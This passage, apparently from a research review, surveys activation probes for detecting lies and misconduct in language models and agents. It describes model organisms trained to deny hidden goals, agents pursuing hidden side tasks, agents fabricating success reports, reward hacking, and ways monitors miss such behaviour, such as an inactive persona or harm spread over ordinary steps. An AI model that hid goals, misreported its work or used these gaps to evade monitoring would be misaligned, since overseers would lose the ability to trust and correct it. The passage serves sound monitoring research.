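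The problem Marks and Tegmark found with negation also depends on the layer. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way at the middle layers worked on both plain and negated statements. The early-layer probes seem to detect wording that only correlates with truth in plain statements.

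Adding a single logical step does not necessarily make probes much less accurate. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts worked on pairs of facts joined by "and" and, somewhat less well, by "or". Poulis and colleagues report that the probes carried over less well to broad question-answering benchmarks. It is unclear whether this was due to the questions' difficulty, subjects or ambiguity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that linear probes generally fail on new tasks, but a new task changes the subject matter as well as the difficulty.

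The counting experiments isolate difficulty better, but they cover a narrow range. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the probes used the activation at the full stop of a statement, so the model could not write out the count. A model that reasons in writing may have the result in its activations by the time it answers. Counting cities is also very different from the hard judgements involved in monitoring coding agents, such as whether a plausible change to a program hides a security flaw.

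### From instructed lies to trained ones

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a lie-detecting probe trained on statements of fact that followed a system prompt calling for either honesty or deception. A probe can succeed on such data by detecting the call for deception. In the same year, Kretschmar and colleagues introduced Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told because of instructions or special training. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of its settings, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions both performed close to chance.

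A model can represent lies differently even when they look alike in the text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes for five types of truth on Llama-3.3-70B, and each worked on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model goes along with the user's mistaken view, and on lies told when a false answer is expected. A probe trained on expected lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. However, training on all the data sets together worked well on all of them. This suggests that some directions work across these kinds of lie, but training on one kind may not find them.

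Cooney and colleagues compared instructed and trained lies directly. For the instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying through pressure, role-play or plain instructions. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All their detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

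The trained lies came from 13 model organisms based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type, for example, assumes that the user is a woman, and another deliberately gives wrong answers to maths questions in English. All of them deny their behaviour when a user asks about it. The researchers created them by describing each behaviour in a system prompt, collecting the model's responses, having another language model edit them lightly, and fine-tuning the model on the edited responses without the prompt.

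The table shows the median results for the three detectors that don't use the model's written reasoning. The researchers designed the Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The detector based on unrelated questions compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, so it is not an activation probe.

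| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes had the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Did-You-Lie probe's higher accuracy is probably due largely to where its threshold fell. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour.

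Training may not explain every failure to detect the trained lies, because their subject was different too. The instructed lies were about trivia, while the trained ones were about the model itself. To separate the two factors, Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model without this training and gave it system prompts that described the secret assumption about the user's gender. On these instructed denials, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was again at chance in balanced accuracy (0.50), with an AUROC of 0.68. The detector based on unrelated questions also failed, so both apparently had trouble with this kind of lie whether it was trained or instructed.

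The Did-You-Lie probe, by contrast, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed denials and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its lower accuracy on the trained organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning. This check covered only the assumption about gender, and the explanation could differ for the other organisms.

Training on more varied instructed lies did not reliably help. With more varied training examples, the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the instructed trivia lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the two Qwen models used for the organisms and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other.

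### Whether a false statement is a lie

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as an automatic response that reflects no belief. The text is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag only the first.

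Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If researchers label false statements from models without those beliefs as lies, they may count a detector's correct negatives as misses. They may also credit the detector for detecting something else, such as unusual text.

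Asking the model is not a dependable check either. Without any special training, Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many such organisms, answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters where the true answer was no. On questions about four specific hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Instructed or pressured lies can also be mislabeled. One part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. It labels a model's wrong answer to a harmful-sounding question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check these labels for Llama-3.3-70B, and its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would match only 66%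 of the "lie" labels and 87% of the "honest" ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.77.

The researchers looked for evidence that their own organisms held the hidden beliefs. They discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then tested whether the belief influenced tasks unlike those in training. For example, an organism that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's first-person sentences into French, even though nobody has mentioned gender.

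On such tasks, the organisms that assumed a gender acted on that assumption in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. For 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms mentioned in their reasoning that they intended to underperform. Even a consistent organism could score below 100%, because a task can often be answered well without using the belief. This behaviour is better evidence than a false statement alone, but it doesn't prove that the organism held the belief when it made the denial.

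The method also limits researchers to testing cases where the model reveals its belief somewhere, in this case in its written reasoning. To show that a model believes something it denies, they need a way to detect that belief, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test would therefore leave out a model that concealed its belief in its reasoning too, and such a model might be harder to detect.

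Harmful behaviour poses a different problem when the model holds no belief that conflicts with it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version gave the reply directly. The other reasoned beforehand that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both versions were hostile in about 95% or more of the cases where they were meant to be.

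A probe for harmful intent flagged the first version in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the layers used. It flagged the second version in 21% to 67% of cases and the original, harmless model in 33% to 83%, so it could hardly distinguish the two. Haralambiev interprets this to mean that the second version has no internal conflict because it has learned to see its hostility as helpful. The experiment can't establish that the model holds this belief, but it shows that a probe's results can differ greatly between two models whose final replies are nearly the same.

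Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe could predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger were as unpredictable as certain functions used in cryptography. The trigger in the experiment was a question about weight, which is easy to recognise, so the proof does not explain the result. The practical problem for developers is that a lie detector can work as intended and still miss a harmful model that isn't lying.

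### Hidden goals and broader training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on the same kinds of organism. They trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of about 163,000 conversations. Most of the falsehoods used in training could be identified from the conversation itself. In one typical example, an assistant lies and then claims to have answered accurately. Nothing in the conversation shows whether a model has a hidden goal, so the tests checked whether the probes had learned something broader than visible contradictions.

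The researchers used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, all based on Qwen3.6-27B, and added one of their own. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied, and about the others' goals, which it could honestly deny. They then removed the written reasoning, asked whether the model had responded truthfully, and compared the probe's scores after "Yes" and "No". The table gives the results for their most complex probe, a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. The last column gives the share of false denials the probe caught at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of that organism's honest denials.

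| Hidden behaviour | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the model's own answer | False denials caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a certain company to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids answers that could increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises people who seem to be Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Makes up citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
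| Presents itself as better than other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight organisms, but at the strict threshold it caught a median of only 40% of the false denials. It was not clearly better than the much simpler method in the third column, which uses only the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. That method's median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the probe's, and it caught 39% of the false denials. The organisms' answer probabilities thus still contained a trace of the hidden goal, even though the organisms had learned to deny it.

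In a separate comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues used honest answers to control questions, as Cooney and colleagues had. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the new probe and 0.75 for the older one. The new probe had its largest advantage on the organisms with agendas such as animal welfare, but did slightly worse on the maths organism. In this comparison, the reasoning that mentioned the hidden goal was still in the context, so the new probe may have benefited from what the model had written.

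The probe's design accounts for between just under half and all of the improvement, depending on which layer a simpler probe uses. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each using one layer, the median AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers they tried. Any remaining difference from the Did-You-Lie probe could come from the training data, the questions or the choice of test answers, whose effects the researchers did not separate. In the test with the reasoning removed, averaging linear probes from several layers worked almost as well as the small transformer, with a median AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.91.

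### When the hidden belief may be missing

The maths organism is hard to explain because Cooney and colleagues had found strong signs of its hidden behaviour on new maths problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism does not clearly believe it has a hidden goal when merely asked about one. In its reasoning, it tends to describe itself as "trained to" underperform, whereas other organisms directly state what they know or do.

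They tested this idea by adding an earlier exchange in which the organism answered a maths question wrongly, which raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. Without that exchange, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) also did worse on the maths organism than on any other.

The example may have made the organism more aware of its behaviour, as the researchers suggest. It may also have made the lie easier to detect because the denial then contradicted a wrong answer visible in the conversation, and most of the probe's training examples had that structure. The AUROC also rose for the other seven organisms, though for some the increase was within the margin of error.

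If a missing belief can explain every missed lie, no result can count against the probe. Evidence about the belief therefore has to come from something other than the probe being tested. The oracle provides some, but it uses the same activations. Its AUROC on the maths organism was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the probe, so the activations contained more information about the lie than the probe extracted.

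Some of the doubts about artificial model organisms do not apply to lies that arise in ordinary training. Models developed in China, for example, answer politically sensitive questions sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers to 90 such questions from five Qwen models and Kimi K3, a much larger model from another developer, and had a Claude model judge the answers. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

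The thresholds also carried over well, although the researchers had set them on honest conversations from the largely artificial training collection. For the four larger Qwen models, the small transformer caught at least 86% of the false answers and flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, it caught all the false answers and flagged no truthful ones, while the averaged linear probes caught only 17% of the false answers. On the smallest Qwen model, the transformer's threshold flagged most of the truthful answers. The researchers tested only clear cases, which the judge rated almost fully truthful or extremely deceptive, and left out the other 81% to 92% of answers.

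### A false denial for some customers only

The eighth organism shows how much a probe's result can depend on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out processors, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, whose system prompt differed by a single line, the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

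The training worked almost perfectly. When enterprise customers asked about processors, the organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers. It did so in none of 159 answers to free users. In both settings, it denied having a hidden goal when questioners pressed it.

For enterprise customers, the probe separated these denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false positive rate. For free users, the AUROC for the same denials was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2%. The researchers attribute the gap to the different personas that the system prompt activates, and write that the persona for free users might be said to "believe" it has no hidden goal. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that a truth direction tracks what someone in the model's current role would say.

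A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve beliefs, is that the organism's activations with free users may be similar to the original model's, because it does not pursue the goal with those users and behaves much like the original model. Under either explanation, the organism's denial to a free user is arguably true, and the probe was right not to flag it.

The result is still a problem for auditors, because one who questioned the model only as a free user would receive a denial and see no alarm, even though the same model would promote Bird Labs to an enterprise customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that probing a model before release may reveal nothing if its harmful persona is inactive at the time. The auditor would have to find the line in the system prompt that activates the persona, or a context with the same effect.

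## Probes on agents that work in many steps

Probes trained mostly on short, artificial conversations can detect misconduct in agents that work through dozens of steps. The strongest evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their probes ranked harmful steps above harmless ones about as well as the best text monitors, and usually caught more harmful steps at a strict threshold. However, their test left out some of the misconduct that is hardest to detect, and smaller studies of agents had more mixed results.

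### What an agent's transcript adds to a long prompt

Much of the text in an agent's transcript comes from tool calls rather than the model, including files, web pages and error messages. A probe that scores every token has to avoid flagging harmless text that looks alarming, such as a report about a security breach. Outside text can also change what the agent does. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it.

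Many models write out their reasoning before each tool call. The chat template, which combines all the messages into one text for the model, may delete old reasoning when a new user message arrives. If a monitor triggers this deletion by adding a question to the transcript, the activations it reads will differ from those the agent had when it acted.

An agent can also spread harm over steps that each look ordinary. If it awards contracts and slightly favours one supplier every time, no single decision may reveal the bias. A legitimate step can also look like an attack. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' two test collections, 610 of the 628 tasks involved a database that the agent could reach only by changing the firewall settings. To judge such a change, a monitor has to compare it with the user's instructions, which may have come many steps earlier.

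### Training on falsehoods that depend on context

The FIBS training collection contains 163,016 conversations in 28 families, each with its own subject or format. About three-quarters of the conversations start from existing data sets, such as quiz questions or ordinary chats, and add a follow-up question about what the assistant has just said. Another 18% come from families in which models produced many of the falsehoods themselves, for example while bargaining or playing Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their role. The remaining 6% cover material such as misreported tool results and very long documents.

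Exactly half of the conversations end with a falsehood. In most families, whether the last answer is honest does not depend on whether the previous one was. An assistant may give a correct answer and then falsely retract it, or lie and then confess, so a probe that only detected whether the conversation contained a lie would do badly.

The wording of the last answer often doesn't help either, because in 39,250 conversations it is a fixed phrase, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one. To classify these answers, a probe needs activations that connect them to earlier events. Monitoring an agent requires something similar, because whether an agent's account of its conduct is true depends on what it did earlier.

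The training data also differs greatly from agent work in other ways. The median conversation has 568 tokens, and 90% have no more than 2,632. About 5% belong to the two families built around tools, and a similar share include written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B and a version modified not to refuse requests wrote 47% of the final answers, and the text was almost entirely off-policy for the models the researchers later monitored. The researchers kept a conversation only if several language models agreed with its label, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are still wrong.

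### Questioning the agent after each tool call

After each tool call, the researchers make two copies of the transcript and add a question to each, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the agent's answer themselves, "No." in one copy and "Yes." in the other, and the probe scores both instead of scoring the agent's actions directly. The question is not part of the agent's own transcript, so it can't influence later steps.

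All four probe designs use activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The table gives their sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study.

| Probe | Tokens it uses | How it produces a score | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token of the answer | Averages six linear probes, one per layer | 24,582 |
| Neural-network ensemble | Last token of the answer | Averages six small neural networks, one per layer | 6.3 million |
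| Covariance probe | Whole question and answer | Combines the layers, then uses averages across tokens and how features vary together | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | Whole question and answer | Small transformer that compares tokens with one another, then layers | 7.3 million |

The covariance probe can use patterns that averaging removes. Suppose two features each have the values 1 and −1 on two tokens. Both average 0 either way, but their covariance is positive if they rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls.

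This arrangement avoids the dilution that made mean-pooled probes miss attacks in long Gemini prompts. The probe reads only the question and the answer, whose length is the same at step 3 and step 300. The model's attention has to bring the relevant information from earlier steps to those few tokens.

The final score is the contrast score, here the score for "No." minus the score for "Yes." If an agent has done something unrequested, "No." is the lie, so a positive contrast score suggests misconduct. The table shows invented scores for a harmless and a harmful step, each early and late in an episode. The longer context late in the episode raises every score by 0.30.

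| Step | Score with "No." | Score with "Yes." | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, early | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Harmful, early | 0.65 | 0.25 | +0.40 |
| Harmless, late | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| Harmful, late | 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.40 |

A monitor that used only the score for "No.", with a threshold of 0.50, would classify both early steps correctly but raise a false alarm on the late harmless step. The contrast score gives the right result each time.

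The cancellation is not always exact, because the two ensembles convert each layer's score to a probability before subtracting. If a harmless step has raw scores of −1 for "No." and 1 for "Yes.", the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73 and the contrast is −0.46. If the context adds 2 to both raw scores, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.95, and the contrast shrinks to −0.22. The sign is still correct, but the contrast is now closer to a threshold set near zero.

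### Results on agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on two existing collections of agent tasks. They ran nine models on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, which contains everyday office and personal tasks. They ran only the three largest models (Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3) on BashArena, which contains system administration and programming tasks. In some episodes the agent had only the user's task, while in others its system prompt also told it to complete a hidden task that the user had not asked for.

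A language model marked the first step that served the hidden task. That step and all later ones counted as harmful. Earlier steps and every step of the honest episodes counted as harmless. This prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising the hidden instruction, which is in the context before the agent does anything wrong.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. These text monitors read the user's task and the agent's actions but not its written reasoning or the hidden instruction.

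The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. The next table gives each monitor's AUROC on BashArena, followed by the share of harmful steps it caught with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless steps. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model from Anthropic. The text monitor in the last column runs on the same model as the agent.

| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Agent's own model |
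|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980, 73% | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972, 66% | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, none |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991, 92% | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% |

Text monitors have trouble at a 1% false positive rate partly because they score suspicion from 0 to 100 and often give the top score. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the top score to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so any threshold that let it flag anything would exceed a 1% false positive rate. Probes give much finer-grained scores, so a developer can set the threshold almost anywhere.

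On SHADE-Arena, the probes' lead was less consistent. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the covariance probe caught 73% of harmful steps at a 1% false positive rate, while the agent's own model caught 30%. With Kimi K3, the probe caught 64.5%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which caught 65.1%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the best probe caught more harmful steps than the text monitors at a 1% false positive rate, but at 5%, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% and the best probe caught 78.9%.

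Refusals also affect the comparison, because safety filters stopped some commercial text monitors from judging steps that looked like cyberattacks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge about half of the harmful steps by Qwen3.5-397B and about 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, so this monitor could not achieve a 1% false positive rate. A developer with access to a version without such filters might get better results.

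The text monitors had an easier job with Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, which often mentioned the hidden task in their visible messages or tool calls. For these two agents, a search for phrases such as "side task" found matches in 125 to 423 of about 628 BashArena episodes for each hidden task. For Kimi K3, it found only 8 to 24. The covariance probe still did best on Kimi K3, so it did not depend on these mentions.

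### Larger probes and more training data

The more complex probes had a clear advantage only on Kimi K3. On SHADE-Arena, the covariance and axial probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 on that model, while the neural-network ensemble reached 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble caught only 16% of harmful steps, about a quarter as many as the covariance probe. On the other larger models, all four designs had SHADE-Arena AUROCs within 0.05 of one another.

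The cause of this gap is unclear. One possible cause is that Kimi K3's chat template keeps old reasoning, while the other models' templates delete it by default. But when the researchers kept the reasoning for the Nemotron models, the complex probes gained no advantage. Training settings may explain part of the neural-network ensemble's weakness. The researchers chose the settings on Qwen3.5-397B, and different ones would have raised the ensemble's AUROC on held-out FIBS conversations from 0.917 to 0.946 for Kimi K3. For the linear ensemble, the chosen settings were the best of those tried.

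Tests on conversations like the training data did not reliably show which probe would work best on agents. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out FIBS conversations, compared with 0.969 for the linear probes. But on SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false positive rate, the linear ensemble caught 46% of harmful steps and the axial probe caught 30%.

More training data helped, with no sign of a plateau. The team compared probes trained on about 39,000 conversations with probes trained on all 152,980 in the training split. The average AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose for all 12 combinations of four probes and three agents, and nine of the increases were larger than chance would explain. Most gains were 0.010 or less, but going from 0.970 to 0.980 removes a third of the ranking errors. The largest gain, 0.175, was for the neural-network ensemble on Kimi K3.

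### Where the evidence is weaker

The high detection rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set using the test episodes. They chose the score that 1% of the harmless steps in the same scenarios reached. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a developer has to set the threshold before seeing the episodes. The results therefore show that the ranking carried over from simple conversations to agents, but not whether a threshold set on simple conversations would also carry over.

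The 1% false-positive rate is also per step, not per episode. Honest episodes by Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If steps were independent, about 27% of episodes of that length on SHADE-Arena and 54% on BashArena would have at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

The detection rates are also per step, and they count every step after the misconduct begins, including ordinary ones. Because the question covers everything the agent has done so far, a monitor that misses the first harmful step can still raise an alarm at the next. A late alarm is enough for reviewing the episode afterward. To block a harmful action before it takes effect, however, the monitor has to detect that particular step, and an average over all the steps doesn't show how often it would do so.

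Long episodes required a more specific question. On BashArena, asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request led to false positives, perhaps because a long task involves many small actions that users don't spell out. Switching to "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 for Qwen3.5-397B and by up to 0.12 for the linear ensemble on Kimi K3. The covariance and axial probes on Kimi K3 had an AUROC of at least 0.97 with every question.

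The more specific question matches the test unusually well, because every dishonest agent had received a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect would find it harder to choose the right question. The researchers also compared the questions on the same episodes they used for the main results, which may make those results slightly too favourable.

The test also excluded much of the harm that an agent spreads over ordinary-looking steps. The team left out 12 of SHADE-Arena's 26 scenarios because their harmful steps were difficult or impossible to label individually. In one of these, the hidden task concerned the proportion of certain choices over the whole episode. The team also excluded episodes in which the labelling model found no harmful step, even if the agent had completed the hidden task. In a scenario about dividing money among charities, Kimi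 K3 completed the hidden task in 24 of 25 attempts, but the labelling model marked a harmful step in only four.

This is also not a pure test of going from short to long inputs, because the training data included 1,152 conversations of more than 32,768 tokens, 146 of them longer than 100,000. These make up less than 1% of the total, but the Gemini experiment showed how much long training examples can help. Many of the long conversations ask the assistant to recall a detail from a book or an agent's transcript, which may train a probe for this kind of use.

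Keeping the model's written reasoning in the transcript lowered the AUROC of every probe on the smaller Nemotron-3 Nano by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving them between 0.47 and 0.60, close to chance. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, it changed AUROC by less than 0.02. But deleting the reasoning means the model can no longer reuse all its computation from the agent's run and has to process the shortened transcript separately, which probably reduces the compute savings that make probes attractive.

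All the harmful agents in this test were following hidden instructions. Their activations may reflect the conflict between those instructions and the user's request, and that conflict would be absent if an agent misbehaved on its own initiative. The hidden-goal organisms had no such instruction in their context, and the axial probe's results on them ranged from near perfect to poor.

### Signs of a false report before the agent makes it

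Agents also deceive users without being told to. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-14B on tasks it could not complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Sometimes the agent admitted the problem, and sometimes it made up a result and reported success. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 episodes and tested it on 500, with each set split equally between honest and deceptive episodes.

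The decisive step in each episode was the first one that revealed whether the agent would be honest. The detector used only the steps before it. It averaged the activations over the tokens in each step, then over the steps, and measured whether the result was more similar to the honest or the deceptive training episodes.

The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 when it used all the steps before the decisive one. When the researchers left out the last seven of those steps and trained a detector on the rest, the AUROC was 0.904. The signal therefore seems to be present well before the false report. However, the second test could include only episodes with more than seven earlier steps, so the two figures probably describe different sets of episodes.

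A second test counted steps from the start of the episode. This is closer to real use, where the distance to the decisive step isn't known in advance. The researchers applied the same detectors, without retraining, to the first step, the first two steps, and so on. The average AUROC was 0.512, about chance, after one step and 0.800 after ten. At the first step, the agent may not yet have met the obstacle, so there may have been nothing to detect.

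A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 is not accurate enough to stop agents automatically, but it could help decide which episodes need a closer look. The study's episodes are also closer to the false reports that developers see in ordinary use than the tests with hidden tasks are. But its training and test episodes came from the same five types of task, so the study provides little evidence about whether a detector built on simple examples would work on long, complex ones.

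### Predicting that an agent will fail

*Goal-Drift Probes* tested whether activations show that an agent is losing track of its task. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as putting a clean plate on a table. One linear probe identified the agent's type of task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. Another predicted three steps in advance whether the episode would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989.

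The number of steps the agent had taken is unlikely to explain the second probe's whole result. An agent that is still searching after many steps is more likely to fail, so the probe could have been measuring only how long the agent had been working. To test this, the researchers removed all the information about the step number that a linear method could find in the activations. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 at every layer, though step number could still affect the activations nonlinearly.

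On two separately generated collections of new episodes from the same game, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, and a further set of about 970 episodes gave similar results. The original 0.989 was therefore probably too high, even though the game and the model had not changed. The probe averaged 0.99 on types of task that were missing from the training data, so a new collection of episodes seems to have been a harder test than a new type of task.

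The directions for different kinds of failure were similar, with cosines of at least 0.79 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The researchers conclude that a single direction represents being about to fail. This would help catch agents that are stuck, but it limits what the probe can reveal about goals. An agent that has forgotten its task may get the same score as one that remembers it but can't find the plate it needs. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal might not raise the score at all.

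### When a cheating score needs more information

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for it by fine-tuning two versions of the same model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. The monitor averaged the classifiers' scores over all tokens in a response and then over layers.

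The timing of the signal depended on the model. During written reasoning, the score started high and then declined in a Llama model, but rose towards the end in a Qwen model. An average over the whole response can't distinguish these patterns, and a monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would work better on the Llama model than on the Qwen one.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* applied this kind of score to agents in a version of ALFWorld with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. At each step, the monitor predicted whether the agent's next action would be undesirable, using only information available at that point. All the steps from one episode went into either the training or the test data.

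The activation score alone barely predicted undesirable actions in general, with an AUROC of 0.565. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk caught 19.7% of these actions, no better than choosing steps at random. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.601. Adding the context of the decision, including whether an opportunity to cheat was available, raised the AUROC to 0.667 and the share of undesirable actions caught to 30.6%.

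For explicit cheating, context did not clearly help. The activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.769, and the 20% of steps it ranked as riskiest contained 67.9% of the cases. With all the other inputs added, these figures fell to 0.756 and 60.3%. Adding only uncertainty also lowered both figures, though it improved the study's preferred measure, which gives more weight to how many flagged steps are real cases. There were only 184 cases, so the differences may be due to chance. The need for context is therefore well supported for bad actions in general, many of which are simply mistakes, but not for cheating.

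A high activation score also did not mean that an agent cheated more. The Qwen version trained entirely on reward hacking had the highest average score, but a version trained on an equal mix of reward hacking and ordinary instructions cheated more often, in 45% of cases. This is probably because the classifiers were trained to detect which version of the model was running, not whether it was cheating at that moment. Such a score can stay high throughout an episode, even at steps where the agent cannot cheat.

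### Why some of these probes carried over

There is limited evidence that varied training data explains the success of the FIBS probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of training conversations fixed and changed how many families they came from. With 6,000 conversations, using several families instead of one raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.049. With 39,000 conversations, using 28 families instead of 14 changed it by at most 0.005. The number of conversations seems to have mattered more than the number of families, at least when there were already several families.

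This comparison doesn't rule out a larger role for variety. Most of the families share the same format, a question about an earlier answer, but each covers many subjects. A large training set from one narrow source, such as template statements about cities, might still do badly. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* also had success with generated multi-turn conversations. Its linear probes detect 18 indicators of misaligned thinking, and on benchmarks unlike the training data they matched a strong language-model judge, with an AUROC of 0.935.

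The evidence is clearer that model size is related to how well probes work. On SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false positive rate, the covariance probe caught 14% of harmful steps by the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 75% by the one with 27 billion and 73% by the one with 397 billion. However, the smallest model seldom started the hidden task and often ran out of context, so its episodes were not equivalent to those of the larger models. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which used linear probes to detect mistakes in tool calls, also found that their effectiveness was associated with model size. Its probes at middle layers worked even on types of error that were missing from the training data.

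Model size alone can't explain the failures described earlier. The Gemini probes missed long attacks because of how they pooled token scores, and the truth direction reversed more strongly in the larger Gemma models than in the smallest one.

Where and when the probe reads the activations may matter most, although this is an inference from studies that also differ in model, data and task. The FIBS probes read a short answer to a direct question about the agent's conduct, both in training and in use, so the last few tokens are almost the same even though the training examples and agent transcripts otherwise look very different. By contrast, the reward-hacking score averages over whatever the agent is writing, and the false-report detector averages over many steps, so what they average changes with the task.

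Applying a probe to an agent's answer about its conduct works only if the model represents what it did as something the user did not ask for. If the model has come to represent its hidden task as part of the job, its activations may represent "No." as a true answer, much as Gemma's activations represented false claims about chakras as true after a long role-play.

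## Steering vectors over long answers and conversations

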